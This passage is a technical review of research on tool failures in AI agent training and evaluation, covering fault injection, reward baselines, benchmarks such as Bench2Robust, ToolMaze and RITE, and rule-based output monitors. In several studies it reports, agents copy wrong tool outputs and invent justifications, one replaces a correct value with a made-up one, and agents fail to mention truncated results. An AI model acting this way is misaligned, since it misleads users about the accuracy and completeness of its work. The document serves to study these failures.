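*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested how the rate of tool failures during training affects a 3-billion-parameter model. Each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. Failure rates up to 5% barely changed the model's test results, but high rates made them worse because the model completed too few tasks to receive useful rewards.

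Suppose a task takes ten calls and the model can't yet recover from faults, so a single one ruins the attempt. At a fault rate of 5% per call, 60% of attempts have no faults. At 20%, only 11% do, and at 40%, fewer than 1%.

### A search engine that gets worse

In 2025, Sun and colleagues tried an early version of this idea to save money. Their ZEROSEARCH experiments replaced Google with a language model fine-tuned to write search results. They estimated that the 64,000 searches in one training run would have cost $587 with Google and $71 with their largest simulator.

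A simulator also lets the developer control quality. One word in its prompt, "useful" or "noisy", determines whether the results help to answer the question. The chance of noisy results rises during training:

chance = start + (end − start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) ÷ 3

where i is the current training step and m is the total number of steps. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance started at 0 and ended at 75%. It was about 10% a quarter of the way through, 25% at the halfway point and 46% at three quarters. The model could therefore learn how to search before the results became unreliable.

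Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant 50% chance of noisy results. The rising schedule gave better average scores, 34.5% against 32.6% for a small Qwen model and 36.1% against 34.8% for a small Llama model. They credit the easy-to-hard order, but less noise could explain some or all of the gain. The Qwen model's schedule rose only from 0 to 25% and averaged about 10%, while the Llama model's averaged about 35%, both below the constant 50%.

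The noisy results were also fairly harmless. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, they contained information about prize money and time gaps but didn't name the rider. It is easier for a model to notice that the answer is missing and search again than to notice that a name is wrong. The final tests used real Google searches that worked normally, so they don't show whether the training helped with a search engine that fails.

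### Why clean and faulty attempts need separate baselines

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. If tools fail in only some of the group's attempts, the average depends on how many attempts had failures as well as on how well the model behaved.

Suppose a model attempts the currency task eight times, four times with a working rate tool and four times with one that times out. The reward deducts for extra steps and gives partial credit for unfinished work. All four attempts with the working tool get 1.0. In two of the attempts with the failing tool, the model recovers and finishes, but the extra steps reduce its reward to 0.7. In the other two, it gives up partway and gets 0.3.

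| Attempts | Reward | Advantage with a shared baseline | Advantage with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean successes | 1.0 | +0.87 | 0 |
| Two recoveries | 0.7 | −0.17 | +1.00 |
| Two failures after a timeout | 0.3 | −1.57 | −1.00 |

Training makes good recoveries less likely if they share a baseline with clean attempts, where the tool works, because the clean attempts raise the average reward above what the recoveries earn. Using separate baselines makes good recoveries more likely. The clean attempts then contribute nothing to training, which is reasonable for a task the model always solves when the tool works.

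If the reward is either 1 or 0, a recovery can't score below a clean success, but sharing a baseline with clean attempts still weakens its training signal. For example, if four clean attempts all succeed and one of four faulty attempts recovers, the recovery's advantage is +0.77 with a baseline computed over all eight attempts and +1.73 with one computed over only the four faulty attempts.

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a shared baseline for clean and faulty attempts, so that the model trains on real failures without "letting them form a contrast of their own." This choice makes more sense because the paper's groups contain only a few faulty attempts. If a group has only one, that attempt is its own average, so a separate baseline would always give it an advantage of zero. Bench2Robust, discussed below, also uses a shared baseline, with eight clean and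 eight faulty attempts and a deduction for long attempts. This setup is close to the one in the table.

None of these projects compares the two kinds of baseline with everything else held constant, so the argument for separate baselines depends on the arithmetic.

### NoisyAgent

NoisyAgent, the method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, uses separate baselines and gradually introduces noise from both the user and the tools. A noisy user is vague, changes their mind or adds irrelevant details. A noisy tool returns an error, a truncated output, wrong or inconsistent information, or a lot of unnecessary text. Qwen2.5-72B generates the noise, and the user's underlying goal stays the same so that the task remains solvable.

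Training starts with clean attempts only. For each type of noise, the program then tracks this gap:

gap = success rate of clean attempts − success rate of noisy attempts

When the gap between the success rates on clean and noisy attempts falls below 0.05, the program makes the noise harder and increases the share of noisy attempts, up to half of the total. For example, if the model succeeds in 60% of clean attempts and 52% of noisy ones, the noise stays at its current level. If the success rate on noisy attempts rises to 56%, the noise increases.

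One weakness of the threshold is that a gap can also be small because the model fails at nearly everything. On travel tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded less than 5% of the time even after clean training, so its gap there could hardly exceed 0.05, however badly it handled noise.

The table averages the results over the six test domains. The clean-trained models, covered earlier, used the same algorithm without noise.

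| Model and training | Working tools | With noise | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
| 8B, clean training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| 8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| 32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% | 75% |
| 32B, clean training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 76% |
| 32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 85% |

Training with noise reduced the share of success lost to noise, while clean training left it almost unchanged. Training with noise also improved results with working tools in all 12 combinations of model and domain, by 0.5 to 3.0 points over clean training. These gains are small and come from only two trained models, but they at least suggest that training with noise doesn't harm performance when tools work.

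An ablation on food-delivery tasks shows which parts of the method matter, using the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | With noise | Working tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Constant noise level | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Training with noise in every attempt worked worse than training with no noise, even when the test was noisy. The model learned very little and stayed close to its untrained level, even with working tools. Keeping some clean attempts therefore seems essential. Raising the noise gradually had a much smaller effect of 1.5 points, or about six of 400 test attempts. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of using separate baselines, because a group with noise in every attempt has only one baseline.

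After training with noise, the model also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks (11.4 per attempt, compared with 13.7 after clean training) and wrote about twice as much text outside its reasoning. In one example, a user wants to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools intermittently give errors. The untrained model finds both orders but then starts recommending desk lamps, while the trained model processes both returns.

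In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model gathered the necessary information but failed to take the final action. Noise seems to have disrupted its ability to finish the tasks more than its ability to understand them. However, training without noise might also have fixed some of these failures, and a comparison with the untrained model can't rule that out.

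There are two reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. First, the main text describes synthetic training tasks, but the appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks the noisy tests are based on. Second, the test noise falls into much the same categories as the training noise. Several of the same researchers built the test, AgentNoiseBench, and in their paper on it, Wang and colleagues had called for training with injected noise. The results show that a model can learn to handle familiar kinds of noise, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

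### Training a large model under noise

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes using this approach on a much larger open model, which has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for each token. The model's reinforcement learning covered more than 20 domains and included noise from users and tools. As in NoisyAgent, the team kept the tasks solvable and increased the noise as the model adapted.

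They compared three versions of the model: before reinforcement learning, after training without noise, and after training with noise.

| Test | Before | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Clean training improved all four scores, but most of the improvement disappeared under noise. On VitaBench, clean training reduced the share of success that the model retained under noise from 63% to 47%. Noise training raised it to 70% without lowering scores when the tools worked. These results are less favorable to clean training than those from the smaller models.

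On τ²-Bench, noise training helped less. Noise still lowered the final model's score by 21 points, about as much as before reinforcement learning. The scores again don't separate the effects of difficult users from those of faulty tools. They also don't independently confirm NoisyAgent's results, because Meituan researchers worked on both projects.

### When to retry, switch or stop

Random faults make it hard to tell good judgment from luck. A model that always retries looks robust if most faults clear on the next call, and a sensible retry gets no reward if the fault lasts. Chen and colleagues at Amazon built Bench2Robust to control which response a task requires.

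Some faults are still random. Each call has a 40% chance of one of nine faults:

| Fault | Chance per call | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6% | A notice that the request timed out |
| Rate limit | 5% | "Too many requests" |
| Server error | 5% | An internal error code |
| Malformed response | 4% | Garbled output |
| Failed authorization | 3% | A refusal |
| Changed interface | 3% | An unknown or missing field |
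| Partial data | 5% | Important fields left empty |
| Stale data | 4% | An earlier status, such as "pending" for a delivered order |
| Wrong value | 5% | A number off by 10% to 25% |

The first six are explicit failures and the last three are silent. A task can have at most five random faults, with no more than two in a row on the same tool.

Each task also belongs to one of three scenarios. In the first, every tool remains usable, so the model can retry. In the second, one tool is blocked for the whole task, but another provides the same information. For example, the model may have to search for a product by name because lookup by product number is blocked. In the third, every route is blocked, and the model should stop and hand the case to a person.

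Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks without the third scenario. Success fell in 69 of the 70 pairs of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which gained six points on a set of 50 airline tasks. That gain and the smallest losses could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 937 retail customer-service tasks. Training began with tasks that only needed retries, added blocked tools, and ended with a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks were impossible. The reward was

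- for a completed task: efficiency factor × repetition factor
- otherwise: 0.3 × share of required actions completed × repetition factor

The efficiency factor loses 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. Partial credit is included because without it, every attempt at 38% of the training tasks would have received the same reward. The repetition factor is 0.5 after three identical calls and 0 after four. This rule seems too strict for some recoveries. If a tool times out twice and an identical third call succeeds, the rule appears to halve the model's reward even though retrying was correct.

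### A written memory of tool reliability

The largest improvement came from a block of text in the prompt that Chen and colleagues call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists how often attempts succeeded after each type of fault from each tool, which tools can replace others, and general rules. Under these rules, the model should retry at least once, check that a replacement tool returned all the necessary data, and hand the case to a person only after trying the alternatives.

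The success estimates come from counting the outcomes of earlier attempts. Suppose 20 attempts hit a timeout on the order lookup, and eight of them still completed the task. If the count starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimate is (8 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or 41%. This estimates the probability of completing the task after a timeout, not the probability that a retry will work, because an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the timeout.

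Chen and colleagues tested the memory and the training separately on 402 retail tasks that the model had not trained on:

| 4B model | Working tools | With faults | With faults and five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no memory | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained, no memory at test time | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

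With the original tools, memory alone added 16.8 points and training alone added 6.3. The gap between them was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, where memory alone raised success under faults from 33.3% to 39.3%, training alone raised it to 37.4%, and both together to 41.4%.

However, training also depended on the memory, which stayed in the prompt throughout because without it the model's random attempts rarely included enough successful recoveries. The 26.4% therefore measures how much of the behavior remained after the memory was removed. There was no comparison run with faults but without the memory, so it's unclear how well the model would have learned from faults alone.

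The 36.9% and 40.8% may also be optimistic, because the system updated its success estimates after each test task using the benchmark's record of whether the task had succeeded. A deployed system often lacks this information. On a larger set that includes the training tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.2% without memory, 37.8% with a fixed memory and 41.6% with updates, so most of the benefit remains without updates. With only the success estimates, it scored 24.9%. With the list of alternatives and the rules, it scored 33.7%, so much of the gain came from information a developer could write as ordinary documentation.

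### Collapse and transfer

At first, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training collapsed within 25 to 30 updates, and more than 80% of the model's behavior became repetition by Chen and colleagues' measure. The penalty grows as the trained model's token probabilities move away from the starting model's, so it limits how far a few lucky or unlucky attempts can push the model.

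A similar collapse can happen without injected faults. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced it to sudden jumps in the probability of certain control tokens. These jumps broke the format of the model's calls, although the model could still use tools in principle. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning made training more stable but left the model weaker on unfamiliar formats and content.

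The penalty isn't always necessary, since NoisyAgent trained with it set to zero. The two projects differ in model, reward and baseline, so it's hard to say which difference kept NoisyAgent stable.

What the 4-billion-parameter model learned from retail tasks helped only a little in other domains:

| Test with faults | Untrained | Trained on retail | Untrained, with memory for the new domain | Both |
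|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| Function calling | 13.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

Training helped the model solve three more of the 200 function-calling tasks and one more of the 114 telecom tasks. On telecom, the model had little room to improve because it solved only 21.1% of the tasks even with working tools. A new memory helped more than training in all three domains, but someone has to supply the alternatives for each domain.

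### Why correct stopping earned nothing

When a task is impossible, the best the model can do is stop and explain why, but the benchmark's checker counts only completed tasks as successes. Chen and colleagues chose not to add a reward for stopping because they feared the model would learn to give up too soon.

If correct stops are rewarded, a model early in training can earn more reward by giving up on every task than by trying to solve them. Suppose a quarter of the tasks are impossible, a correct stop and a completed task each earn 1, and the model completes 20% of the solvable tasks. A model that stops immediately on every task earns 0.25 on average, while one that always keeps trying earns 0.20 × 0.75, or 0.15.

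A stricter reward could avoid this. The software that blocks the tools can record which tasks are impossible and which routes the model tried. The model could then earn a reward for stopping only if the task was impossible and it had tried each reasonable alternative. The reward could also require the final message to describe the problem correctly, so that the model couldn't earn it by inventing a result.

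Any encouragement to stop at the right time came from the rules in the memory. The share of training attempts that the model handed to a person rose from 23.7% before it saw impossible tasks to 33.3% afterward. Some of that increase was appropriate, because some later tasks were impossible, but the figures don't show how many handovers were correct. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that the model learned when to stop.

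### Changing the model or the software around it

For a developer whose tools often fail, the Bench2Robust results suggest changing the software first. A written memory works with any model that accepts a prompt, and the developer can correct it as soon as a tool changes. But it makes each task more expensive. In runs with faults, it raised average token use from about 70,000 to 110,000 per task, partly because the untrained model gave up earlier without it.

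The surrounding software could also retry some calls itself. At the Bench2Robust fault rates, a call has a 26% chance of an explicit failure and a 14% chance of a silent one. If the software repeats each explicitly failed call once, and faults are independent, explicit failures reach the model in only 0.26², or about 7%, of cases. But silent failures rise from 14% to about 18%, because some retries return wrong data. Automatic retries can also duplicate payments and bookings. Chen and colleagues didn't test this simple alternative, so we don't know how much of the memory's benefit it would provide.

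Training helps more where the memory helps less. For timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, the memory raised success by 18 to 25 points, and training added only 1 to 7 more. For failed authorizations and changed interfaces, the memory added about 12 points and training another 10 to 13. For wrong values, the memory lowered success by 4.6 points, while training raised it by 10.5. These figures are only a rough guide because the tasks could contain several kinds of fault.

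Training also requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. The 8-billion-parameter NoisyAgent run took several days on 32 high-end graphics processors. Such training makes more sense for a company that trains its own model for many users than for one that connects an existing model to a few tools.

Dong and colleagues combine the two approaches by using written advice only during training. They collected 1,170 recovery rules from pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model works without the rules. A copy of the model, given the relevant rules, then scores each token the model wrote, and training favors the tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability.

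Removing this step lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 45.9 to 43.7 on the τ²-Bench part of AgentNoiseBench and from 12.3 to 9.5 on the VitaBench part. The full system scored higher than NoisyAgent on the first part (45.9 to 37.6) but lower on the second (12.3 to 14.2). The two systems were trained on different data, and the full system was already much stronger than NoisyAgent on τ²-Bench with working tools, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for teaching recovery.

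### How closely simulated faults resemble real ones

Chen and colleagues describe their 40% fault rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. They also tested lower rates:

| Calls with a fault | Untrained, no memory | Trained, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 5% | 53.2% | 62.2% |

At a 5% fault rate, the combined method still added nine points and scored close to the 63.9% it reached with working tools. That nine-point gain is more relevant to most developers than the 22-point gain at the highest fault rate. The table doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of training, so the benefit of training alone at low fault rates is unknown, though it is probably small given the results above.

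The content of the faults may matter as much as their frequency. Dong and colleagues tried to make their faults realistic by running agents on nine public benchmarks and logging 177,700 tool outputs. Of these, 24,510 (about 14%) were errors, which they sorted into eight families for use in training. The model therefore sees more varied and authentic error wording than a single fixed message would provide.

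But an error message doesn't always show what caused the error, so the collection may include many errors that the agents caused. Dong and colleagues also inject all eight families equally often to give the model enough practice with rare ones, so the real messages don't appear at realistic frequencies. A collection of error messages also contains no silent failures.

Real faults also tend to occur in clusters, while random injection makes each call fail independently. The blocked tools in Bench2Robust are closer to a real outage, but retrying after a timeout in Bench2Robust can never duplicate an action, so the model gets no practice checking whether a payment went through before trying again.

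None of the noise-trained models was tested on live services during real failures. A developer who records tool outputs could run an easier test by training a model on faults from one period or group of services, then replaying faults from another, including their timing and whether each action took effect. If the model still recovers, it has probably learned more than the simulator's fault patterns.

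## Wrong tool outputs that give no error signal

A model can't recover from a tool failure it hasn't noticed. A timeout notice or an error code makes a failure easy to notice, but a silent failure looks like any other tool output, so the model has to find the evidence itself.

### What could give a wrong output away

In the currency task, the correct rate is 0.92 and the tool wrongly returns 9.2 or 0.85. A model has four things to compare the rate with:

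| Comparison | Rate of 9.2 | Rate of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | Far too high, since a dollar and a euro are worth about the same | Plausible |
| Earlier outputs in the trace | Conflicts with an earlier 0.92 | Also conflicts, if the trace contains an earlier rate |
| A reasonable range and unit | Outside a range such as 0.5 to 2, and exactly ten times too high | Inside the range |
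| A second source | Conflicts | Conflicts |

If the trace contains no earlier rate for comparison, the model can ask the same tool for the rate from euros to dollars. The correct answer is 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.087. The two rates should multiply to 1, but 0.85 × 1.087 is about 0.92, so one of them must be wrong. This check fails if the tool calculates both rates from the same stale record, because it then returns 1.176 and the product is 1.

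The range check can be a few lines of code instead of a language model. The code can reject any rate outside 0.5 to 2 and, if the tool returns a date, any rate with an old date. The date may be the only clue in the output that a rate of 0.85 is stale. Without it, even a model trained to predict tool outputs would probably miss the error.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. They made the outputs wrong by changing a digit of the correct answer (for example, 25 to 21), adding or removing digits (25 to 205), or flipping the sign (25 to −25).

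Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best results without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. Sun and colleagues then added a disclaimer to the prompt, saying that the tool can give incorrect answers and asking the model to verify the output. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | Correct without the disclaimer | Correct with it |
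|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Two more elaborate warnings did no better overall. One added a confidence score that the researchers had calculated from the correct answer. The other was a checklist that matched the ways they had broken the calculator. Both gave the model information it wouldn't have in real use.

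In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half of the outputs were correct. GPT-4 and Gemini judged 89% to 97% of them correctly. The larger models caught most errors even on problems they couldn't solve, so a model can sometimes reject a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. But after a warning, GPT-3.5 and Command-R also rejected many correct outputs.

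Whether a model rejected a wrong tool output depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. Replacing 123 with 119 changes two characters and shifts the value by 4, while replacing it with −123 adds one character and shifts the value by 246. A model may therefore miss a large error that changes few characters.

Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on errors they hadn't planted, which came from the object detector and action planner of a simulated household robot. The models did worse on these errors. Their best F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100.

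### ToolMaze

Arithmetic is a favourable case, because the model can redo the calculation. Most tools return information that the model can't work out.

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze (June 2026) from 270 simulated tools for travel, shopping, finance and similar work. Each of its 400 tasks runs once with working tools and once with each of four types of fault (explicit or silent, transient or persistent), which makes 2,000 test cases. In 100 tasks, there is only one route to the answer, so when a persistent fault blocks it, the model should stop and report the problem. In the other 300, the model can switch to another tool or sequence of tools.

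The models attempted the faulty tasks with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about tool failures. The table shows the share of tasks completed by two of the nine models:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient explicit fault | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Persistent explicit fault | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
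| Transient silent fault | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Persistent silent fault | 6.0% | 25.25% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With working tools and the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks and Gemini completed 71.25%. Under transient explicit faults, the warning recovered nearly all of Claude's lost performance, so the model could retry but often didn't without a reminder. Under silent faults, Claude failed almost three-quarters of the tasks even with the warning. The warning raised GPT-5.5's average completion rate across the four faults from 31.2% to 43.6%.

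These silent faults are fairly obvious. They include outputs that break the laws of physics, contradict themselves or well-known facts, lack required fields, or have nothing to do with the request. Most are closer to 9.2 than to 0.85, which makes the low scores more worrying. The prompts may partly explain the scores, because they required every fact to come from a tool call and forbade the model to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge. A model could interpret this as an instruction to trust its tools.

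With the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 81% for transient explicit faults and 28% for transient silent ones. For persistent faults, the rates were 38% for explicit and 18% for silent. The difference is smaller for persistent faults because they are already hard to recover from when they are explicit.

Larger models completed more tasks but were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points in task completion when tools worked and 4.9 more points in recovery. This pattern is rough because the six models come from several families that differ in more than size.

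Some later models have also struggled with ToolMaze. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, with silent faults and the warning in the prompt. MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7 Max each completed five. Both ran without extended reasoning, but a reasoning budget of 8,192 tokens made almost no difference to two DeepSeek V4 models in the same test. There are no results from this test for GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

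### From noticing an error to fixing it

A model may have a low completion rate because it misses errors or because it notices them and responds badly. *RITE* (October 2026) separates these two causes, using nine workflows from a company's online shopping platform. Every model starts from the same recorded histories, which come in 167 sets of three. In each set, one history ends in a correct value, one in a plausible wrong value and one in an explicit failure. The model then continues freely and can get the correct value by calling the original tool again.

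| Model | Success with the correct value | With an explicit failure | With a silent error | Noticed the silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K3 | about 78% | 55.5% | 30.2% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the ten models under silent errors, but still lost almost half of its normal success rate. A model counted as noticing an error only if it reported that something was wrong and then acted on it, for example by consulting another tool.

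The model often failed the task even when it noticed the error. Its success rate in these runs was 65.5% when it called the original tool again and 38.7% when it didn't. In one run, the model recovered the correct time window for a live video, used it to fetch the comments, and then replaced it with a ten-minute window it made up.

Tian and colleagues found a similar problem with recoverable faults. In 48.6% of failed runs, the model kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early.

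In *RITE*, models noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. A wrong category can look normal until the model compares it with the rest of the user's history. In one example, a user had read an article about stocks, but the record listed its category as "Pet/Cat". GLM-5.2 looked at the user's video history, found comedy and daily life but no finance, and took this as confirmation of the category. It then recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

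The test omits stale values, such as an old 0.85 with no date attached, because the agent would have no evidence that they were out of date.

The success rates are probably too low. In a sample of 100 answers, the automatic judge accepted 69, while a majority of human judges accepted 89. The same automatic judge graded all three conditions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates themselves.

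### Why warnings help in some tests and not in others

Warnings helped a lot with the calculator and in ToolMaze. In Kraishan's tests, an instruction to check each result had no measurable effect, and the rate of noticing silent failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The instructions, errors and measures were all different:

| Test | Instruction | Typical silent error | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Wrong answer to a sum the model can redo | Correct final answer |
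| ToolMaze | Tools may fail; check for missing fields and unreasonable values; stop and report if no route works | Impossible or contradictory output | Task completed |
| Kraishan's test | Briefly check whether each result is what you expect | Number off by 20% to 60%, or a list missing an item | Whether the next message treats the output as a problem |

Kraishan suggests that a general instruction loses its effect when the model is in the middle of a task, whereas the calculator test involved a single output. This can't be the whole explanation, because ToolMaze tasks also take many steps and the warning helped there.

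The wording is a more likely reason. The ToolMaze prompt lists what to look for and how to respond, including stopping and reporting when no route works, which counts as success on some of the tasks. Kraishan's instruction doesn't mention that tools can fail, although the ordinary prompt already included an instruction to keep going if a tool behaved unexpectedly. A model may also be unable to detect a number that is off by 20%, however carefully it checks.

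Whether a prompt appears to help also depends on whether a study measures noticed errors or solved tasks, and on which models it tests. *RITE* tried a prompt that asked models to treat every result as potentially unreliable and to reflect on it before using it. All three models tested noticed more errors and called the original tool more often, but success rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more tasks than it did without the prompt.

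Running the ToolMaze prompt on Kraishan's tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

### Silent failures that nobody planted

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of real tools that connect agents to scientific databases. They manually checked 198 test cases for 15 of these databases and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 came from the database's programming interface (API) and 25 from the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent.

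Most of these failures involved missing information. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but its API leaves this out. ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards its overall classification of a variant, but the wrapper drops that mark. In both cases the call succeeds, and the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

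The agent also misread some complete outputs. ChIP-Atlas, a database of how proteins bind to DNA, reports a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q measures the chance of a false result. A score of 50 means Q is 0.00001, but the agent treated the score as a general confidence rating.

Singh and colleagues observed that the agent usually reported explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short. They don't say how often this happened. They wrote the test cases around suspected gaps, so the 91 out of 198 isn't a failure rate for scientific tools.

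The ranges and consistency checks from the currency example wouldn't catch most of these failures, because every value the tool returns may be correct. Retrying wouldn't help, because the gap is permanent. The wrapper's developer is better placed than the model to fix it, for example by returning the total number of records along with the first 1,000. Filters that check only for error messages would also leave these failures in the training data.

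### Training models to ignore misleading text

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of contexts containing text that doesn't help with the task. They took questions from 11 datasets and added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage written to look relevant. For most models, the last kind lowered scores the most. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on simulated retail customer service from 74.8 to 25.2.

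Giving models tools such as a document search and a calculator improved their results when the context was clean, but made them worse than the models alone when the context included misleading text. Lee and colleagues think that agents trust tool outputs too much and carry early mistakes into later steps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the decline. The misleading text also came with the question, not from a faulty tool.

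They then trained three models on a dataset with similar distractions. These are the average scores with misleading passages, using a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's weakest results:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
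| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already has. Recovery traces helped the models described in earlier sections, so this result is stronger evidence about fine-tuning on this dataset than about fine-tuning in general.

An outcome reward did better, but it rewards a correct answer equally whether the answer came from the useful text, memory or luck. Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a reward for the reasoning. The model quotes or paraphrases the helpful information inside a marked passage, and it gets the extra reward only if a judge model finds that the passage matches a reference.

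RARE added about two points to the outcome reward for each model in the table, which is less than the paper's "strong robustness gains" suggests. On the two sets of tool-use tasks, it slightly lowered one of Qwen3-4B's scores and slightly raised the other. The largest gain in the paper also seems to be an error. With random documents, the listed average for Qwen3-4B rises from 38.1 to 55.5, but the 11 individual scores give a harmonic mean of about 44.7.

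The idea could still be useful for silent failures. If a developer plants a wrong rate of 0.85 in one service and leaves the correct rate of 0.92 in another, the developer knows which output is reliable and can reward the model for relying on it for a good reason. But RARE rewards finding good information, and a model that has seen only 0.85 has no good information to find. That model would need a reward for deciding to check another source, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

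### Checking outputs against learned rules

Software outside the model can do some of the checking. The Outcome Monitors system learns rules from traces of working tools and applies them to each new output. It accepts a rule only if every example fits and there are enough examples. Typical rules are that

- a field which repeats part of the request has to match it
- a number that has always been positive has to stay positive
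- an order's status has to be one that the tool has returned before
- a start date can't come after an end date.

If an output breaks a rule, the system adds a note describing the problem and listing other tools the model could use. The system doesn't block the output or choose the next step. Clean traces therefore also serve as a record of what normal outputs look like.

A rate of −0.92 would break these rules, as would an output without its usual date. Both 9.2 and 0.85 would pass, because the rules include no numerical ranges. A developer would have to add a range to catch 9.2.

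On the 80 ToolMaze tasks, four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 28.1% of attempts with the notes and 10.9% without them. In a separate test, Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of alternative tools from the notes, and the gain disappeared. Putting the list back raised completion by 11.4 points. This fits the evidence on prompts, where a warning seems to help more when it includes an action to take.

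The notes helped with only some faults. On retail tasks, they raised the number DeepSeek V4 Flash completed from 6 to 20 out of 50 when the tool returned an impossible order status. When the prices didn't add up to the payment, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the notes, apparently because it could often finish without the correct total.

These tests favour the system, because its rules can express many of the planted faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore tried faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the rule types. Overall detection fell to about 46%. The rules caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. In one of the real incidents, an agent mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident analysis of it.

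Task completion didn't change on these faults, and the models already finished about two-thirds of the tasks without help. Finishing a task didn't always mean the result was right, however. The wrong value spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed.

### The cost of suspicion

Any method of noticing silent failures will also flag some correct outputs. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that a method flags, and a the share of correct outputs that it flags, then

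share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

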